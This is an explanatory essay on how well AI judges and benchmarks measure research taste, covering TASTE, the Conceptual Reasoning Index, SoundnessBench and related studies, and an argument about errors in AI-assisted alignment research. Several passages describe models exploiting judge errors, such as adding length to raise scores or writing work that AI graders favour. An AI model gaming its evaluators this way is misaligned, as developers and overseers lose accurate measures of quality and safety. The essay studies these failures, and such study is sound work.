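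Optimizing for a judge's score also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the score for each answer is the answer's quality plus an independent random error, and both vary by the same amount. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its quality and its error will each be expected to be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so half of the apparent improvement is error. The chosen answer is still much better than a typical one, and in this simple case picking from more answers always helps.

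Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. If GPT-5-mini's scores for the plastics arguments partly reflect a preference for length itself, a model trained on those scores can score higher by adding words instead of reasons. Errors that human raters share with the judge are worse still, because the human ratings used to check whether the model has improved would contain them too.

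Real gains can accompany the use of an imperfect judge to select answers. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt tasks four times and used another copy of GPT-5 to choose the best attempt. They also told the model to check its work, for instance by looking at its documents as images. Human experts then preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The researchers credit the new instructions, and the result does not isolate the judge's contribution. But human comparisons of the final documents are a better check than a rise in the judge's own scores. A judge that passed a test on ordinary answers may fail on answers that a model has learned to write for it, so a team has to collect human ratings both before and after training.

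## Research proposals: expert judgment as the only standard

The experts in GDPval compared finished work, so an accountant could open a spreadsheet and check the totals. A research proposal has no results to check. Suppose someone proposes to train a model to admit its mistakes in programming, then test whether it also admits mistakes in medical advice. A reader has to decide whether the project deserves four months of two people's time before anyone knows the result. Even a clear result won't show whether another project would have been a better use of that time.

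*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are "hard to supervise", meaning human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems don't pursue harmful goals, contains many tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they study weaker models or artificial situations and have to judge what the results imply for the real system.

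Some AI developers want models to do more of this research, because AI may improve faster than people alone can study its risks. A model that helps choose projects must judge proposals well, but the only standard available before a project starts is the opinion of experts, who often disagree.

### How TASTE got its labels

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them, four researchers to a question, in three steps:

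1. Each researcher worked alone and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each group of three proposals.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their scores.

They had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal.

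Because two people who have just talked to each other will agree more, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two members of the other pair, whom they call held-out researchers. The table shows how often a researcher and a held-out researcher preferred the same one of two proposals.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
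| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The initial judgments agreed only slightly more often than coin flips would, and discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement among strongly confident judgments rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the increase could easily be chance. Strongly confident judgments made after discussion did agree clearly more than 50% of the time, possibly because discussion helped people recognize which of their opinions they could defend, even if it didn't improve their opinions in general.

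For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions because all overall scores used the same scale. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and the gold label for each is the preference of the one researcher whose ratings qualified it.

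To estimate human accuracy, the team drew a held-out researcher's score at random for each proposal in a pair and checked whether the proposal with the higher score matched the gold label. It did in 77% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model tested, at 60%, and the least accurate was at about 41%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used language models to sort the disagreements by cause.

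| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
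| Other | 19% |

More careful reading, clearer writing and better background knowledge could have prevented many of the disagreements in the third to sixth rows, which make up 37% of the total, but the two largest causes would remain. In the example about admitting mistakes, one researcher might expect the habit to carry over from programming to medicine, while another expects it to stay in programming. Running the experiment could settle that. But if one researcher wants new ideas and the other wants projects that are likely to work, they may still disagree after seeing the result.

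The table describes disagreements from discussion before Baig and colleagues filtered the data, so the final 92 pairs probably contain fewer misreadings and close calls. If each researcher rated an equal number of proposals, the ten made about 14,000 pairwise comparisons, counting pairs from different questions. Only 166 passed the confidence and score filters. TASTE therefore tests whether models recognize strong preferences and provides little information about the ordinary cases on which researchers were close to chance.

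### What 92 pairs can show

If a model's preferences are unrelated to the labels, it will score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs 95% of the time. Fable 5's score is at the edge of this range. The range should be wider, because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, and a model that misjudges one proposal can get up to ten pairs wrong. If this reuse halves the information in the test, the range becomes roughly 36% to 64%.

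Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models. If the models' preferences were unrelated to the labels and to each other, the best model would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it did better than chance. When it rated proposals one at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%, but this adds only a little evidence because both results come from the same pairs.

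The human figure of 77% is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues calculated it from 85 pairs after leaving out seven in which the held-out scores were tied. Counting each tie as half right would lower it to about 75%. Four popular proposals appeared in too many pairs, so the team had to drop some of those pairs, and other choices of which to drop would have given figures between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

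Baig and colleagues chose their filters to select pairs with a clear preference, then tested how the filters affected agreement on the same data they used to estimate human accuracy. If those tests influenced the final choice of filters, the estimate could be too high, because some of the agreement might be due to chance and not recur with new proposals. They also point to an error that lowers the estimate, since two researchers who use the five-point scale differently will sometimes appear to disagree about a pair when they don't. These data do not show whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

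Models could score above 77% even if that figure were exact. As with the simulated annotators, a perfect judge could match more of the labels than that, about 87% if all the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes.

The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers. One set 38 of the 92 labels and the other set 27. Four researchers set none, mostly because few of their judgments combined strong confidence with a large gap in scores. A model could do badly on TASTE because it has poor judgment or because it disagrees with these two people. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their researchers may not represent the field.

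The proposals had been selected in an unusual way that could make the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had rated early drafts in groups of four, and only the best of each group was kept. A model also chose the best of ten polished versions of each final proposal, so most weaknesses that a model can easily detect had probably been filtered out before people saw the proposals. The written instructions told the researchers that current models were bad at distinguishing typical model ideas from those of experienced researchers, and asked them to show better taste. This was reasonable advice for finding good research, but it may have encouraged people to mark down whatever models tend to rate highly.

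### Scores below chance

In a test with two options, a model can score far below 50% only through bad luck or by consistently preferring the wrong answers. Fable 5 seems to have preferred the wrong answers on one group of pairs. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it must have scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would score that low less than 2% of the time.

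The likely cause is that models and people judged these pairs by different standards. The instructions told the researchers to pay little attention to how well a proposal answered the question, since all the proposals did so well enough. The models received the same instructions, but their written justifications suggested that they had decided by fit with the question on 42% of these pairs, compared with 5% of pairs from different questions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 apparently scored 23% because it responded to a real difference between the proposals that it should have ignored, so the score doesn't show that it understood nothing about them.

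Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results suggest that judgment about proposals doesn't improve automatically as models get better at other work. The test is still as small as it was in August, so the results are only weak evidence about which model has the best judgment.

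A consistent preference could explain Astra's low score. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what a user wants, and that is very good at producing work AI graders rate highly. If Astra also prefers such work when it judges proposals, and the researchers marked it down as typical model output, Astra would choose the losing proposal more than half the time. New pairs labelled by the same researchers would show whether the low score was due to chance. Labels from other researchers would show whether Astra judges proposals poorly or just differently from the two people who set most of the labels.

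Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some of the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a bias towards the first proposal does not directly affect the score. But a model whose answers depend so much on the order probably has no stable assessment of the proposals.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) address questions that experiments can't settle. They argue that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. Their dataset contains short texts that each defend a position on a topic such as ethics, voting or AI safety, along with critiques of that position.

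One text presents an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A second critique is that the "ought" is in the other premise, since anyone who calls all of her moral beliefs true endorses them. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree about both critiques without agreeing on whether facts alone can ever support a moral conclusion.

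Besides the overall score, raters judge several specific qualities. Centrality is how much the position depends on the point under attack, and strength is how successful the attack is. Another critique concerns the claim that approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates, frees voters from thinking tactically. According to the critique, someone who likes A and B and hates C still has a reason to vote only for A if C has no chance of winning. Four people rated it:

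| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The raters' strength ratings range from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores are close. Finnveden apparently saw a nearly decisive attack on a minor point where Cooper saw a weaker attack on a more important one. Cooper and colleagues therefore score models using only the product of the two ratings. These examples do not show how often raters agree across the dataset.

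The main metric measures whether a model ranks two critiques of the same position in the same order as the human rater. The loss is zero if it does and otherwise equals the difference between the human scores, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.3 gives a loss of 0.6. GPT-5's average loss over 255 positions was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Extra reasoning made little difference for most models, perhaps because developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming.

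Emery Cooper alone supplied the reference ratings for this comparison. She rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest AI raters, which can correct oversights but may also have moved some of her ratings closer to theirs. Cooper and colleagues note that critiques written by models are usually weak and their own long critiques are nearly always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing who wrote a critique.

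### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, and is now part of an index of three tests. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe it:

| Test | Weight | What counts as success | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Matching human ratings of arguments | About 85 |
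| ACCoRD | 20% | Giving logically consistent answers | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answering questions about decision theory correctly | About 100 |

With these weights, the best possible score on the index is about 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

The LMCA limit of 85 is an estimate of how well a perfect judge of arguments would match imperfect human ratings. It is based on the agreement between expert raters. A model could exceed this limit by learning Emery Cooper's habits, because she rated all but 16 of the arguments. To check her ratings, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Cooper and colleagues report that people agree with each other much more than they agree with models.

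ACCoRD doesn't require agreement about the answers. An evaluator might ask one copy of a model how likely an AI system is to deceive its developers, and another copy how likely the system is to deceive them and avoid detection. The second probability can't be higher than the first, so comparing the answers can expose some bad reasoning even when nobody knows the true probabilities. However, a model can be consistent and still be wrong about both.

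Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on the index but was near chance on TASTE, where Fable 5 came first. The reversal may mean that judging an argument and judging a project require different abilities. An objection to a philosophical claim can often be judged from its text alone, while the value of a project depends on facts about models, earlier research and the time available. The reversal may also just reflect the small number of pairs in TASTE.

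### Predicting journals

Researchers can avoid asking a few experts for opinions by using decisions that institutions have already made. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned published articles into short research pitches and had people and models guess the standing of the journal that had published each one. The pitches contained the research question and the theory but no methods, results or names. In management research, there were 120 pitches from four tiers of journals:

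| Who guessed | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 general models, on average | 31.1% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on earlier journal outcomes | 59.2% |

The best model, Qwen3-4B, is small but was trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with their journals' tiers. The editors knew their field but had no such training for this task, and each pitch received only about three of their votes. Individual editors agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of at most 0.05. In other fields, the best trained models scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

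Gong and colleagues see this as evidence that journals' decisions contain a collective judgment that individual experts can't reproduce. But a journal's tier also reflects which topics are in fashion, and a model can learn which topics each journal tends to publish without learning what makes research good. The trained models agreed with one another much more than the people did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.60, but models that had learned the same fashions would also agree.

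An article's acceptance by a leading journal may also depend heavily on its data and results, which the pitches left out. An editor could correctly judge an idea promising and still be marked wrong because the study was poor. Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy, not a measure of true quality. Their experiment shows that the trained models predict journal tiers from pitches better than editors do. Showing that the models have better judgment would require comparing them with editors on an outcome that journals do not decide, such as whether the findings hold up when others repeat the study.

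### Keeping only the clear cases

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' scores for submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They started with 35,209 submissions and kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness. They dropped papers with middling scores, had a model extract each remaining paper's original research plan without the results, and checked the plan against the paper. This left 1,099 proposals, about 3% of the submissions, with high soundness scores for 641 and low scores for 458.

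With ordinary instructions, the 12 models called 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals sound. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong:

| Average over 12 models | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Low-soundness proposals rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| High-soundness proposals accepted | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Average of the two | 58.9% | 58.2% |

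The last row shows that strict instructions made the models harsher but no better at telling the two groups apart. GPT-5.4 is an extreme example, because it had the best balance under ordinary instructions, rejecting 64.6% of the weak proposals and accepting 74.6% of the strong ones, but rejected every proposal under strict instructions. A developer who looked only at the rate of false approvals, which fell to zero, would miss that the model had also rejected every strong proposal.

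These mistakes are harder to excuse because the proposals were filtered to exclude those on which reviewers seriously disagreed. However, the reviewers had read complete papers, and some may have given low scores because of problems that appeared only in the results. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 proposals from the research plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so it is unknown how much the researchers would have agreed with one another.

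The filter also makes the test less informative about everyday use. A model that screens real proposals will mostly receive the kind that Ho and colleagues removed, where reviewers disagree or give middling scores. It could be less accurate on those, and there may be no clear label to measure its accuracy against.

### Waiting for the results

Some tests of research judgment use later outcomes, such as citations, as the standard. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) ranked 38 papers on training language models by the citations per month each received in its first 15 months, then checked whether a model would rank their methods in the same order. Counting citations doesn't require a panel of experts, but Gong and colleagues point out that citations also depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections.

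*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results more directly. A model designs experiments and interprets the results for one of eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate AI agent writes the code. At least two experts had tried each problem. If the model matches an expert's score using half as much computing power for experiments as the expert did, it counts as having twice the expert's experimental taste. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

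This result is compatible with the poor scores on TASTE, because Sherburn gave the models a problem and a way to measure success. Safety researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

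Experimental results could also resolve some of the disputes in TASTE. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalize, a team can run the experiment and see who was right. Running a random sample of the contested proposals would show which researchers make better predictions, and whether any model does better than they do. This would be expensive and would not settle disputes about how much the results matter.

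### Mistakes that experts share

The agreement figures don't measure whether the experts are right. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from the history of physics. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light waves travel through a substance called the aether. A panel of them would probably have agreed about which aether experiments were most promising, and a model that learned to match the panel would have scored well. Physicists gave up the theory because later experiments contradicted it.

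Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on the same process. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer may release it, and the harm could come before anyone finds the mistake. They argue that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone:

1. People judge some research tasks in a systematically flawed way.
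2. A model that learns from their approval learns to produce work that looks right to them, including work with errors they don't notice.
3. Reviewers catch the obvious errors, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that people tend to miss.
4. Developers then base a decision about safety on research that everyone finds convincing.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make mistakes that their peers miss. But they expect AI mistakes to be harder to find, because training selects for work that people approve of and because models may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake across many studies.

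Shared mistakes matter most when someone combines several studies. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each study's risk comes from one assumption that all three share, they will all miss it in about 5% of cases, or 50 times as often. Even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly, someone who treats their errors as independent will be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

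TASTE supports only part of this argument. It shows that experts' judgments about proposals are noisy, but it can't show whether they are also systematically wrong, because its only measure of quality is the experts' own opinions. Asking more researchers would average out the noise but would not correct a false belief that they all share. Higher agreement after discussion could come from corrected misreadings or from beliefs that most of the field shares.

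Cooper and colleagues' approach is a partial reply, since people may be able to judge individual arguments well even if they are bad at judging whole proposals. Bowkis and colleagues discuss dividing a hard judgment into easier ones, a strategy that is part of scalable oversight. They object that existing methods have no good way to combine the easier judgments when these depend on each other. For example, ten people might agree on the strength of each objection to a safety claim but overlook that all the evidence for the claim rests on the same untested assumption.
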